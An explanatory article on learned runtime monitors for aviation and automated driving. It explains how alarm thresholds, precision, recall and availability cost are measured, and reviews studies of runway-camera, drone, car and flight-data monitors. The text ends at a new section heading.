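# Learned runtime monitors for aircraft and autonomous vehicles, and the problem of showing that they catch rare hazards

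## What a runtime monitor does and how its errors are counted

A runtime monitor is a component that checks a system during operation and raises an alarm, or triggers a safe response, when it classifies conditions as unsafe. One example is the terrain awareness and warning system on airliners, which calls out "sink rate" when the aircraft is descending too fast for its height and "pull up" when the ground is so close that the crew must climb at once. People wrote that system's rules by hand, whereas engineers build a learned monitor by fitting a model to collected examples so that it can separate ordinary conditions from suspect ones.

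A runtime monitor is meant to detect hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm if nothing intervenes. The International Civil Aviation Organization defines the word in much the same way, and the European Operators Flight Data Monitoring forum (EOFDM), a voluntary industry group, adopts that definition in *Flight Data Monitoring Analysis Techniques and Principles* (2021). A flight with a hazard may well land normally, but the hazard is still worth detecting because the next flight with the same hazard might not.

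### From sensor to fallback

Very different kinds of monitors follow the same steps. Sensors deliver data, such as an airspeed, a laser range or a camera image. The monitor turns the data into a score that rises as conditions look worse. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, which triggers the fallback, the system or person that takes over.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a factory robot that must not run into people. Its monitor calculates how much room the robot needs to stop and compares this with the distance to any obstacle the laser has found, which requires no machine learning. Monitoring is harder when the response depends on what the obstacle is. A car's emergency brake should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle, and a laser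 range alone does not tell the two apart. Cars use neural networks on camera images for this, and the networks can be wrong with high confidence, so the monitor has to check the network. One design uses a second network, an autoencoder, which learns to compress ordinary images and rebuild them. It tends to rebuild familiar scenes well and strange ones badly, so the rebuilding error can serve as the score, and the designers set the threshold during training.

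Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of these monitors do not investigate what should happen after an alarm. The usual fallbacks are a simpler controller that does not use the suspect network, a human driver, or emergency braking. A simpler controller is hard to design for a vehicle that needs machine learning to perceive its surroundings. A driver may not react in time, and braking hard on a motorway is itself dangerous.

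### A written limit and a fitted one

The rules for a landing approach are an example of a hand-written monitor. The Flight Safety Foundation (2000), a non-profit that issues safety advice to airlines, recommends that speed stay between VREF and VREF plus 20 knots. VREF is the reference speed for landing, normally 30% above the speed at which the aircraft stalls. The aircraft should also sink no faster than 1,000 feet per minute. It should meet both limits by 1,000 feet above the airport when the crew is flying on instruments, or by 500 feet in visual conditions. Under this guidance, an approach that becomes unstable below those heights requires an immediate go-around, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. Airspeed is the sensor reading, the excess over VREF is the score, 20 knots is the threshold and the go-around is the fallback.

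Analysts who write such rules take their limits from the aircraft's flight manual and the airline's own procedures. Where neither gives a figure, EOFDM suggests looking at the spread of values in past flights. It also describes a confirmation time, the number of seconds a condition must last before it sets off an alarm, which prevents alarms from single spikes in the data. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *GM2 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* gives examples of events worth a rule, such as a high-speed rejected take-off, but does not set exact limits, which depend on the operator and the aeroplane type.

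Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a monitor with fitted limits for a camera system that finds the runway during landing. For every training image they computed four properties: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy (roughly how varied the pixel values are). They fitted a curve to the spread of each property and marked off the extremes, using a cut-off such as 1%. The monitor flags a new image as an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one unlike the model's training data, if any of the four properties falls outside its range. The brightness limits therefore come from the training images, but a person still chose the cut-off, which serves the same purpose as the 20-knot limit.

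A written rule has the advantage that anyone can read and dispute it, but it catches only what its writers thought of. Oehling and Barry (2019), in *Using machine learning methods in airline flight data monitoring*, ran a learned outlier search over about 1.1 million flights at an airline that already had 134 types of written rule. The search found three flights in which the aircraft flew a full circle on final approach, one of them at very low altitude. The airline had no rule for this because nobody there, or at its software supplier, had considered such an event. However, a learned search also flags many harmless flights, because it looks for anything unusual.

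Either sort of rule makes sense only within a stated operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the designers intend the system to work. The term comes from automated driving, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted it for machine learning in aircraft. Dario and colleagues limited the runway detector's ODD to clear daylight, with the whole runway in view and the aircraft between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and banked by no more than 10 degrees. Simple written limits are enough to check the aircraft's position and attitude. Their monitor did not check the weather because the image records contained no information about it.

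### During the flight or after it

A terrain warning is useful for only a few seconds. Other detectors search recordings after the flight or drive, when it is too late for a fallback to help that vehicle.

Airlines call this flight data monitoring, and EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025) sets out the steps. The aircraft records its parameters throughout the flight. The airline routinely collects the recordings, and software picks out departures from procedure and abnormal values. Safety staff use the results to find hazards and to check that earlier remedies are working. European rules require such a programme for commercial air transport aeroplanes with a maximum take-off mass above 27,000 kg. The 2025 decision added the first minimum performance objectives for the main steps to the accompanying guidance, and these apply two years after publication.

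The pace is slower than that of a cockpit warning. For offshore helicopters, EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-SPA* asks operators to validate at least 80% of significant events within 15 calendar days of detection. This sets a deadline for reviewing alarms and doesn't measure how many hazards the software finds. Oehling and Barry's outlier search took 100 hours of computing. Developers of road vehicles store camera frames from vehicles in use so that people or other models can label them later. A proposed UN regulation on automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists under *ADS*, includes a framework for monitoring and reporting after deployment.

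The consequences of an error depend on whether the monitor runs on board or checks records afterward. On board, a false alarm may make a car brake or an aircraft break off its landing, and a miss can end in a crash within seconds. When the monitor checks records, a false alarm uses up an analyst's time, and a miss leaves a bad procedure or a gap in training in place for later flights.

### Counting right and wrong alarms

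In an invented example, an airline group operates 1,000,000 flights, and 100 of them contain a hazard. Its detector raises 1,000 alarms, at most one per flight, and 80 of these are real.

| | Hazard | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 true alarms | 920 false alarms | 1,000 |
| No alarm | 20 misses | 998,980 correct silences | 999,000 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of real hazards that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The miss rate is the remainder, 20%. Precision is the share of alarms that correspond to real hazards, here 80 out of 1,000, or 8%. The base rate is how often the hazard occurs, here once in 10,000 flights.

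The same detector can therefore be described as "80%" or "8%", depending on the measure. The two figures differ largely because of the hazard's low base rate. Suppose the hazard were ten times as common and the detector still flagged the same shares of hazardous and safe flights. It would then raise 800 true alarms and about 919 false ones, and its precision would rise from 8% to 47%.

A monitor with low precision can still be useful. At the airline that Oehling and Barry studied, the written rules had produced 1,982 real events and 6,654 false ones over three years, a precision of 23%, which the airline considered workable. The learned search had a precision of 16%, with 22 real events in 134 alarms, but 17 of those 22 were new to the airline.

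Accuracy, the share of all flights that the detector classifies correctly, is a poor measure when hazards are rare. In the example it is (80 + 998,980) / 1,000,000, or about 99.91%. A detector that never raises an alarm misses every hazard but still classifies 999,900 flights correctly, so it scores higher, at 99.99%. Ferreira and colleagues warn that accuracy can mislead on unbalanced data, and data on rare hazards are highly unbalanced.

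All of these figures depend on someone deciding which hazards are real. In Oehling and Barry's study, the airline's review pilots decided, and their severity ratings differed slightly when two reviews covered the same occurrence. Researchers who monitor neural networks mostly count the network's errors instead, although not every error creates a hazard. If the network misses a pedestrian, the car may kill someone, but if it mistakes a tree for a street lamp, the car's behaviour may not change.

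### Moving the threshold

The airline in the example could raise or lower the detector's threshold. The figures in the top and bottom rows below are invented, like the others in the example.

| Threshold | Alarms | Real | Missed | False | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 50% | 25% |
| Middle | 1,000 | 80 | 20 | 920 | 80% | 8% |
| Low | 10,000 | 95 | 5 | 9,905 | 95% | 0.95% |

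Every flight that sets off an alarm at the high threshold also sets one off at the lower ones, so a monitor with a lower threshold still catches every hazard it caught at a higher one. But lowering the threshold also adds false alarms. Going from the high threshold to the middle one catches 30 more hazards, with about 26 extra false alarms for each. Going from the middle to the low one catches another 15, with about 600 extra false alarms for each.

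Written rules involve a similar choice. EOFDM gives the example of an aeroplane whose manufacturer sets the hard-landing limit at 2.1 g. An airline that sets its threshold below 2.1 g can learn how close its landings come to the limit. With a threshold above 2.1 g, it sees only landings that were already hard enough to need maintenance.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposed measures that separate safety from availability for monitors that act during operation. Safety gain is the amount of hazard that the monitor removes. Residual hazard is the amount that remains, which in the simplest version is the share of all situations that are dangerous and that the monitor lets through. Availability cost is the share of safe situations in which the monitor wrongly intervenes. In the invented example, the residual hazard is 20 flights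 in a million and the availability cost is just under 0.1%. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same measures to a car's perception system, where each unnecessary intervention makes the system less available.

Real figures can be much worse than the invented ones. Dario and colleagues tested their runway detector on 2,212 synthetic images, and it made an error on about 20% of them. The monitor with the fewest false alarms caught a fifth of those errors and wrongly rejected 6.6% of all images. Three different monitors in series caught about half of the errors but wrongly rejected 31% of all images, or 39% of those the detector had handled correctly. Adding monitors, much like lowering a threshold, increases both catches and false alarms. Dario and colleagues concluded that the availability they reached was too low for safety-critical use.

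Choosing a threshold therefore depends on how serious false alarms and misses are, and on knowing how many misses there are, which is hard to find out. Reviewers can measure precision by checking the 1,000 alarms and counting the 80 real ones. To measure recall, they also need to count the 20 misses, which are spread among 999,000 unflagged flights, about one in every 50,000. Oehling and Barry reported precision for both of their methods but not recall, explaining that a review pilot would have to go through tens or even hundreds of thousands of flights, nearly all uneventful, to find enough misses.

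Mistakes in setting the threshold are lopsided in the same way. If a limit is too tight, it produces many false alarms and somebody investigates, but a limit that is too loose can go unnoticed because airlines rarely review flights that set off no alarm. EOFDM sensibly advises testing a new rule on flights with known events, but somebody had already noticed those events by other means. We can calculate the 80% recall in the invented example only because the example stipulates 100 hazards. No real airline knows its total, and missed hazards are by definition unflagged, so it is hard to see how an airline could know that its detector catches 80% of them.

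## What onboard learned monitors look for and how well they catch errors

An airline cannot count the hazards its detector missed, but researchers testing a monitor on a neural network can label every test image, run the network and count its errors. They can then measure exactly what share of those errors the monitor caught. In the tests described below, that share is often low, and the monitors that catch more errors usually also reject many images that the network handled correctly.

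### Three targets on one runway camera

The runway detector that Dario and colleagues monitored draws a box around the runway in each camera image during landing. A monitor can look for three problems with this detector.

The aircraft may be outside the operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions the system was designed for. For example, it may be 5 nautical miles from the runway or banked by 20 degrees. An ODD monitor can detect this from the aircraft's position and attitude sensors, without using the image.

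An image can be unlike the training data even when the aircraft is where it should be, for example because low sun has bleached the picture or dirt covers part of the lens. An OOD monitor compares each new image with the training images and flags it if the difference is too large.

Even when the position is normal and the image is ordinary, the network can put its box around a taxiway or find no runway at all. A model-error monitor looks for signs of these errors of the model itself in the network's internal values or output. Dario and colleagues call this out-of-model-scope monitoring, where the model's scope is the set of images on which it is correct.

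Researchers use these terms inconsistently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, uses "OOD" for all of these problems and distinguishes them using the example of a traffic-sign detector. For a car built for the European market, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the ODD but barely covered by the training data. The network may also have failed to learn a sign because of the training settings its developers chose, which leaves a gap in the model. The distinction is useful because each problem has a different remedy. The developers can keep the car out of China, collect more pictures of the rare sign, or retrain the network with other settings.

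Dario and colleagues reserve the term out-of-distribution (OOD) for methods that examine only the input. They class the many published "OOD detectors" that read the network's internal values as model-error monitors, because an alarm from one could mean either that the image was strange or that the network misread an ordinary one.

### Why unfamiliarity is only a proxy for error

Checking for unfamiliar inputs makes sense because neural networks generally perform worse on data unlike their training data. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss flight software company, addressed this in a joint report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024). The report calls a check that inputs fit the right distribution an essential prerequisite for guaranteeing performance on new data.

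But a network that meets that prerequisite can still be wrong about a particular image. Suppose a network is correct on 95% of familiar images. A perfect OOD monitor would let all the familiar images through, including the 5% the network gets wrong. It would also reject unfamiliar images the network would have handled well, such as a hazy picture where the runway is still easy to see. Dario and colleagues cite Guérin and others, who concluded that OOD detection is at best a rough proxy for a model's errors.

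In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) ran a standard object detector on 2,693 ordinary photographs of people and counted a photograph as a failure if the detector missed even one person. They then used AUROC to measure how well different monitors separated failures from successes. AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a worse score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect monitor gives 100%. Three established out-of-distribution (OOD) methods scored between 52% and 54%, little better than guessing. A monitor they had trained on examples of the detector's failures scored 92.9%.

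The monitor compares two numerical descriptions of the same photograph, one from inside the detector and one from DINO, a large general-purpose vision network. Training brings the two descriptions close together when the detector found everyone in the photograph and moves them apart when it missed someone. A large angle between the descriptions triggers the alarm.

As Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison favours the trained monitor because the OOD methods never saw a labelled failure. Without any monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people. It found 84.5% in the photographs that the trained monitor accepted, but only 69.1% with a simpler monitor trained on the same labels, so labels do not explain the whole difference. With the three OOD methods, it found about 65%.

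Unfamiliarity is more informative when the images change. On sets of cartoons, sketches, paintings and other unusual pictures, two of the three OOD methods improved to 66% and 69% AUROC, while the trained monitor fell to 80%. None of these pictures came from a road camera, so the figures do not apply to cars. On the set closest to driving, which contained rain, snow and fog, the trained monitor raised the share of people found from 66.1% to only 71.4%.

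### How the monitors work, step by step

The ODD monitor for the runway camera calculates six values from the aircraft's position and attitude, and rejects the image if any value is out of range. Besides the limits on distance, descent path and bank, the aircraft must be within 4 degrees of the runway's direction as seen from the touchdown area, with its nose between level and 8 degrees down and turned no more than 10 degrees to either side. Engineers can verify these range checks with established methods, which is an advantage in aviation.

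Even a range check may need its input computed first. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) that checks its height above the ground. Satellite navigation gives the height above a smooth mathematical model of the Earth, so the monitor has to load a terrain map and subtract the elevation of the ground below.

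The OOD monitor is also DLR's idea, which Dario and colleagues adapted for the runway. It reduces each image to four numbers between 0 and 1:

- Brightness is the average grey value of the pixels, divided by the maximum of 255.
- Saturation is the average strength of colour, again divided by 255. Haze tends to lower it.
- Entropy measures how varied the grey values are. If p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i, the entropy is H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i). It is 0 for a uniformly grey image and 8 if all 256 values are equally common, so the monitor divides it by 8.
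- The amount of edges is the share of pixels at which the image changes sharply. The monitor finds them with a filter that responds to differences between neighbouring pixels, and counts every pixel where the response is at least 25 out of 255.

The developers fit each number with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. The monitor rejects an image if any number falls in the most extreme 1% or so of its distribution.

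Checking each number separately can miss unusual combinations. An image might be fairly bright and have fairly few edges, with neither value extreme, even though no training image had both. Torens and colleagues therefore also used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image is from the average of the training images, accounting for how the four numbers vary together.

To detect errors of the model itself, Dario and colleagues used a method that compares the network's internal values with those from correct detections. The developers first run the trained network over the training images. For each correctly detected runway, they record the list of numbers in the last layer before the output. They group similar lists and note the lowest and highest value of each number in each group. Each group's limits form a box with one dimension per number, which would be a rectangle if there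 were only two numbers. These boxes are separate from the ones the network draws around runways. In operation, the monitor rejects a new detection if its list falls outside every group's box.

This method is fast and leaves the network unchanged. But it checks the network's detections, so it has little to check when the network finds no runway.

Monitors can look for model errors in several other ways. The simplest is to reject any output that the network gives a low confidence score, although networks can also give wrong outputs high scores. An ensemble runs several networks on the same image and treats disagreement as a warning. Conformal methods calibrate a cut-off on held-out data to guarantee a miss rate under stated assumptions. Consistency checks use knowledge of the scene to flag implausible detections, such as a runway that changes shape from one frame to the next or vanishes and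 reappears.

### The formulas for safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Let n be the number of test images. In the simple versions that Dario and colleagues used, each measure is a count divided by n:

- Safety gain = (images that the network got wrong and the monitor rejected) / n
- Residual hazard = (images that the network got wrong and the monitor accepted) / n
- Availability cost = (images that the network got right and the monitor rejected) / n

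Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate. If every error counts as a hazard, safety gain divided by the error rate is the monitor's recall. Availability cost is calculated as a share of all images. Dividing instead by the number of images that the network got right gives the share of safe situations in which the monitor wrongly intervenes.

These versions treat every error as equally dangerous and every image as a separate event. The original definitions in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* are more general. They assign each moment of a drive or flight one score for safety and another for progress with the mission, and add up the scores that follow from each output of the network:

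- Safety gain = average of (safety with the monitor − safety without it)
- Residual hazard = average of (safety with a perfect network − safety with the real network and its monitor)
- Availability cost = average of (mission progress without the monitor − mission progress with it)

A monitor can do well when its results are counted image by image and poorly when they are counted in accidents. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with automatic braking and a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times with different disturbances to the camera image, such as smoke or sun flare. The monitor stopped the car if the contrast was too low or if a detection appeared too suddenly to be plausible. It had a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065 when measured image by image, so it caught about three quarters of the errors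 with little loss of availability. But it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced the car's availability by 80%. A single false alarm ended the drive in this simulation, so the car was also unavailable for all the remaining frames.

Under the general definition, safety gain can be negative. Guerin and colleagues give the example of a drone that has to make an emergency landing in a city. If the monitor wrongly rejects a good landing site and there is no other, the drone opens its parachute wherever it is.

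### Results on ordinary runway images

Dario and colleagues started with 12,212 synthetic images generated with Google Earth Studio. They kept only the 7,868 (about 64%) that fell within the position and attitude limits of the ODD. They split these by runway, because images of the same runway are so alike that a random split would have tested the network on images much like those it was trained on. This gave them 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of 5 other runways for validation.

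The network was YOLOv5-n, a small version of a common object detector that suits the limited computing power on board an aircraft. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. The researchers kept images outside the ODD in this set to test the ODD monitor. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a box in the wrong place. They used a strict standard for placement, requiring the overlap between the drawn box and the true one to be at least 70% of the total area the two covered.

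The network made an error on 20.2% of the images. The first three columns of figures in the table below come from Dario and colleagues, and the last two are calculated from those three.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of errors caught | Share of all images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22.8% | 20.5% |
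| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20.3% | 19.1% |
| Model-error | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 19.8% | 10.6% |
| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 36.6% | 34.9% |
| ODD + model-error | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 36.6% | 27.7% |
| OOD + model-error | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35.1% | 27.3% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48.0% | 40.8% |

The three monitors together caught about 215 of the images that the network got wrong, just under half, and missed 232. They also rejected about 688 images that the network got right, so roughly three out of four rejections were needless.

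The monitors complement each other, as Dario and colleagues point out, since the gain from a combination is nearly the sum of the separate gains. But the last two columns suggest that the ODD and OOD monitors did hardly better than random rejection, which would catch about 20% of the errors if it rejected 20% of the images. Only the model-error monitor clearly beat chance, catching almost 20% of the errors while rejecting about 11% of the images. All three together rejected 40.8% of the images and caught 48.0% of the errors, where random rejection would have caught about 41%.

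Keeping only the images that passed all three monitors therefore lowered the network's error rate just slightly, from 20.2% on all images to 17.7%.

The ODD monitor is meant to keep the system within the conditions that its designers have tested, so it would be unfair to judge it only by this standard. But the figures imply that the network was wrong on 22.4% of the images outside the limits and 19.6% of those inside, so the limits did not separate the conditions in which it worked from those in which it failed. The OOD monitor seems to have a similar problem. A cut-off of around 1% should reject only a few per cent of images that resemble the training set, yet this monitor rejected 19% of the test images. The 79 new runways probably looked different from the 22 in the training set, but the network still worked on most of them.

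The study doesn't establish how well such monitors catch rare hazards. Errors occurred on about one image in five, so the test included 447 of them, enough to measure the share caught fairly well. But a dangerous failure that occurred on one image in 100,000 would most likely not appear in a test set of 2,212 images. The results also don't show whether rare failures would be easier or harder to catch than common ones. Many of the errors may have been harmless, such as a box slightly too large in one frame of a long approach.

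### Fog, blur and noise

Dario and colleagues then damaged the test images in five ways (extra brightness, fog, two types of blur and random noise), each at three severity levels. They left the recorded position and attitude unchanged, so the ODD monitor could not detect the damage, and they tested only the other two monitors. The table shows some of the results, as shares of the images that the network got wrong and of those it got right.

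| Test images | Network wrong | OOD monitor: wrong images rejected | OOD monitor: right images rejected | Model-error monitor: wrong images rejected | Model-error monitor: right images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Brightness, small | 28% | 85% | 80% | 23% | 12% |
| Fog, medium | 26% | 76% | 79% | 22% | 12% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
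| Defocus blur, medium | 42% | 100% | 100% | 22% | 20% |
| Noise, large | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

On undamaged images, the model-error monitor and the out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor caught about the same share of errors, but the model-error monitor raised fewer than half as many false alarms. On most of the damaged images, the OOD monitor caught far more errors, in several cases all of them.

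It did this by rejecting nearly every image. Under heavy noise that is the correct response, because the network is wrong on four out of five images. But in medium fog the network was still right on 74% of the images, and the OOD monitor rejected those slightly more often than the ones the network got wrong, so it was detecting the fog, not the network's errors. Dario and colleagues consider the high rejection rate acceptable because such conditions are rare. That seems reasonable if the pilot or another landing aid can take over, but less so for an aircraft that depends on the camera.

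Frosted blur shows a weakness in the choice of image properties. At medium severity, it almost doubled the network's error rate, but it seems to have left the four properties mostly within their usual ranges, and the OOD monitor rejected about as many images as it did when the images were undamaged.

The model-error monitor did worst under heavy noise, where it rejected 46% of the correct outputs and only 6% of the wrong ones. Dario and colleagues explain that the monitor depends on the network's internal values, so disturbances that affect the network also affect the monitor. Another likely explanation, which they did not test, is that noise makes the network miss the runway entirely, leaving no detection for the monitor to check. In either case the monitor fails when the network does, which limits how much it can add to the safety of the whole aircraft. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering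 out damaged images with an OOD monitor first, then using the model-error monitor for finer judgements.

### A flight test with a drone

ODD limits worked much better in DLR's flight tests at Cochstedt airport in Germany in October 2022. Torens and colleagues wanted an air taxi to check for people on its landing site before descending. They tested this with a drone in place of the air taxi and mannequins in place of people. The ODD allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, inside a fixed area of the airfield. The team chose these limits based on the available training data and their own engineering judgement.

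The drone recorded 6,993 images over twelve flights, and the team labelled 587 of them, chosen at random. Across all the labelled images, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. Within the operational design domain (ODD), it found 87%, and 96% of its detections were correct.

This difference is far larger than the one between runway images inside and outside the ODD. However, the DLR team deliberately flew half of the flights outside the limits. On one flight the drone flew at 80 metres, where a person covers very few pixels, and on two others the team tilted the camera by 45 degrees. The limits therefore excluded conditions in which the task was plainly harder. The size of the improvement also depends on how many such flights the team chose to make. Torens and colleagues did not report how many correct detections the limits would have discarded.

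On the last flight, the team covered the lens with three layers of transparent tape to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, so monitoring only those three properties would have missed the fault. The amount of edges fell to 0.01 or less, whereas no image from the flights within the ODD scored below 0.1. A threshold between these values would have caught every blurred image with no false alarms. This result is encouraging, but the fault was crude and constant. The monitors only displayed their warnings to an operator on the ground, as the team had not yet connected them to the autopilot.

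In an older taxiing study, *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann used similar properties to choose between two networks for simulated aircraft that follow a runway's centre line by camera. They first mapped the conditions in which each network performed well. One was better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the lens, while the other was less sensitive to dirt. The monitor switches to whichever network suits the conditions, or to a simpler fallback if neither does. In one example rule, the image must stay fuzzy for 10 seconds before a switch, so that the system does not keep switching back and forth. They did not report how often the monitor was wrong.

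### Tests with road vehicles

Researchers have also put monitors on real road vehicles, though not always in a way that produces error rates. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), Aslam, Habib and colleagues fitted two monitors to a Volkswagen ID.3 and tested them in a car park in Clausthal, Germany.

The first is a consistency check between a network that uses the camera and another that uses laser measurements. It checks only objects in a zone around the car that grows with speed and curves with the steering, because disagreements about distant objects would cause constant alarms. In a test, the researchers put a box with a poster of a car on the road. The camera network classified the poster as a truck and the laser network did not recognise a vehicle, so the monitor stopped the car. The full design uses a majority vote among several networks. With only two, the monitor can detect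 a disagreement but not which network is right, and it raises no alarm if both miss the same object.

The second monitor looks for unfamiliar content in the camera image. It raised an alarm for a person lying on the road, a posture missing from the training data, and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the perception network with the recorded images, the network recognised the person on the next run and the monitor raised no alarm. Aslam and colleagues describe this as a qualitative evaluation. Two staged scenes show that the equipment works, but they don't provide a miss rate. The researchers have not yet tested the planned switch to a simpler perception system.

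The available figures come from recorded images. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi and colleagues trained several monitors to predict when a car's object detector would miss something, using the weather, road type, time of day and simple image properties such as brightness and contrast. Their own monitor learns readable rules, which they also used to write an ODD. They tested it on about 2,300 images within that ODD and compared it with a decision tree, a neural network, a simple statistical classifier and a monitor that raised alarms at random.

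When any missed object counted as an error, the random monitor had a safety gain of 0.202. The decision tree reached 0.193 and the statistical classifier 0.185, both at a slightly lower availability cost than the random monitor. The researchers' own monitor rarely raised an alarm, so its availability cost was only 0.014, but it left almost all of the errors in place and had a safety gain of 0.018.

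Salvi and colleagues then counted only the misses that could make the car hit a stopped vehicle ahead. These made up roughly 0.5% of the images, or about a dozen, so this test is much closer to the problem of rare hazards than the runway study. The neural network caught about 85% of them but needlessly rejected 77% of all images, so it was not much better than chance. The researchers' own monitor needlessly rejected 3% and caught none. Salvi and colleagues argue that it added little safety because the ODD had already excluded the worst conditions. But the monitor was there to catch the dangerous misses that remained, and a dozen images are too few to show whether it would catch any in a larger sample.

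## Learned searches of flight and gearbox records

Airlines that search their flight recordings have far more data than the researchers who tested runway cameras, but hardly any of their flights are labeled.

### What fixed limits leave out

The traditional search looks for exceedances, moments when a recorded value passes a fixed limit. Each rule checks one value, or a few, at a stated point in the flight. If a crew extends the flaps late and arrives a little fast and high, but stays just inside every limit, no rule produces an alarm, even if almost no other crew at that airport has flown that combination.

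The recordings also contain much more than the rules use. In *Discovering Anomalous Aviation Safety Events using Scalable Data Mining Algorithms*, Matthews, Das and colleagues at NASA describe recorders that store several hundred parameters about once a second. A two-hour flight with 300 parameters produces more than two million numbers. A learned search compares these numbers across flights and ranks flights by how much they differ from the rest. This is how Oehling and Barry's search found the full circles on final approach.

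### A kernel method, from recording to ranked list

NASA's Multiple Kernel Anomaly Detection (MKAD) is an early example, which Das, Matthews and colleagues introduced in *Multiple Kernel Learning for Heterogeneous Anomaly Detection*. A kernel is a function that takes two flights and returns a number for their similarity. Flight data mix switch settings, such as "gear down", with continuous readings, such as airspeed, so MKAD uses separate kernels for the two and combines them:

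1. The software writes out each flight's switch settings in order and finds the longest series that two flights share. If one crew selects flaps 1, gear down, flaps 2, full flaps and another selects flaps 1, flaps 2, gear down, full flaps, the longest shared series has three of the four entries, a similarity of 0.75.
2. It averages each continuous reading over short intervals, replaces each average with a letter for its level, and compares the strings of letters in the same way.
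3. It combines the two similarities of flights a and b as K(a, b) = w × K_switches(a, b) + (1 − w) × K_readings(a, b), where the analyst chooses a weight w between 0 and 1.
4. A one-class support vector machine, a model that needs no examples of hazards, uses these similarities to fit a boundary around the bulk of the flights. The analyst decides in advance what share of them may fall outside, for example 1%.
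5. The score of a flight x is Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ) − ρ. The xᵢ are the training flights on or beyond the boundary, the αᵢ are their fitted weights, and ρ sets the boundary's position. A negative score puts the flight outside, and the most negative scores go to the top of the reviewers' list.

Because the fourth step flags a fixed share of flights, the number of outliers is a poor measure of how safe the airline is. With a share of 1%, a search of 10,000 flights produces about 100 outliers however safely the airline flew that year.

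NASA has published the code, and its *MKAD (Open Sourced Code)* explains that analysts can substitute other kernels as long as they meet a mathematical condition. But the method gets slow as the fleet grows, because 10,000 flights require nearly 50 million pairwise comparisons.

Clustering methods such as ClusterAD group similar flights and flag those that fit no group. The method in *An Incremental Clustering Method for Anomaly Detection in Flight Data* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2020) updates the groups as new flights arrive, without repeating the whole analysis. Melnyk, Banerjee and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-Markov Switching Vector Autoregressive Model-based Anomaly Detection in Aviation Systems*, looked for unusual segments within a flight, which gives reviewers a place to start.

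### An autoencoder for landing approaches

Recent work often uses autoencoders, which are networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. *Improving Variational Autoencoder using Random Fourier Transformation* (2026) applies an autoencoder to ten series of readings from airliners on final approach, including position, orientation, speed and the positions of control surfaces.

Three minutes of ten readings taken once a second come to 1,800 numbers. The first half of the network, the encoder, reduces them to a short list of perhaps 20 entries. In a variational autoencoder each entry is a small bell curve with a mean and a spread, and the software draws one random value from each. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds all 1,800 numbers from those values. Training minimises the sum of two quantities:

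loss = rebuilding error + distance of the bell curves from a standard bell curve

The rebuilding error is usually the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt numbers. The distance term discourages the network from memorising individual flights and keeps similar approaches close together in the compressed list.

After training, the rebuilding error is used as the anomaly score. If most crews extend the flaps at a certain stage, the network will tend to rebuild a late-flap approach with the flaps out earlier than they actually were. This produces a large error, mostly in the flap readings, and moves the approach up the ranked list. A reviewer can also see which reading contributed most to the score.

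The 2026 study used flights on which experts had labelled three types of anomaly, involving flaps, flight path and speed. The network did not see these labels in training. This is a reasonable test of an unsupervised method, but it measures recall only on known kinds of event. An earlier multiple-kernel search had also processed this dataset. If the experts mainly labelled flights which that search had flagged, agreement with their labels would overstate how many hazards the new method finds.

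Engineers use the same approach for machinery. *Aero-engines Anomaly Detection using an Unsupervised Fisher Autoencoder* (2025) applies it to engine data, where known faults are also scarce.

### Unusual flights and dangerous ones

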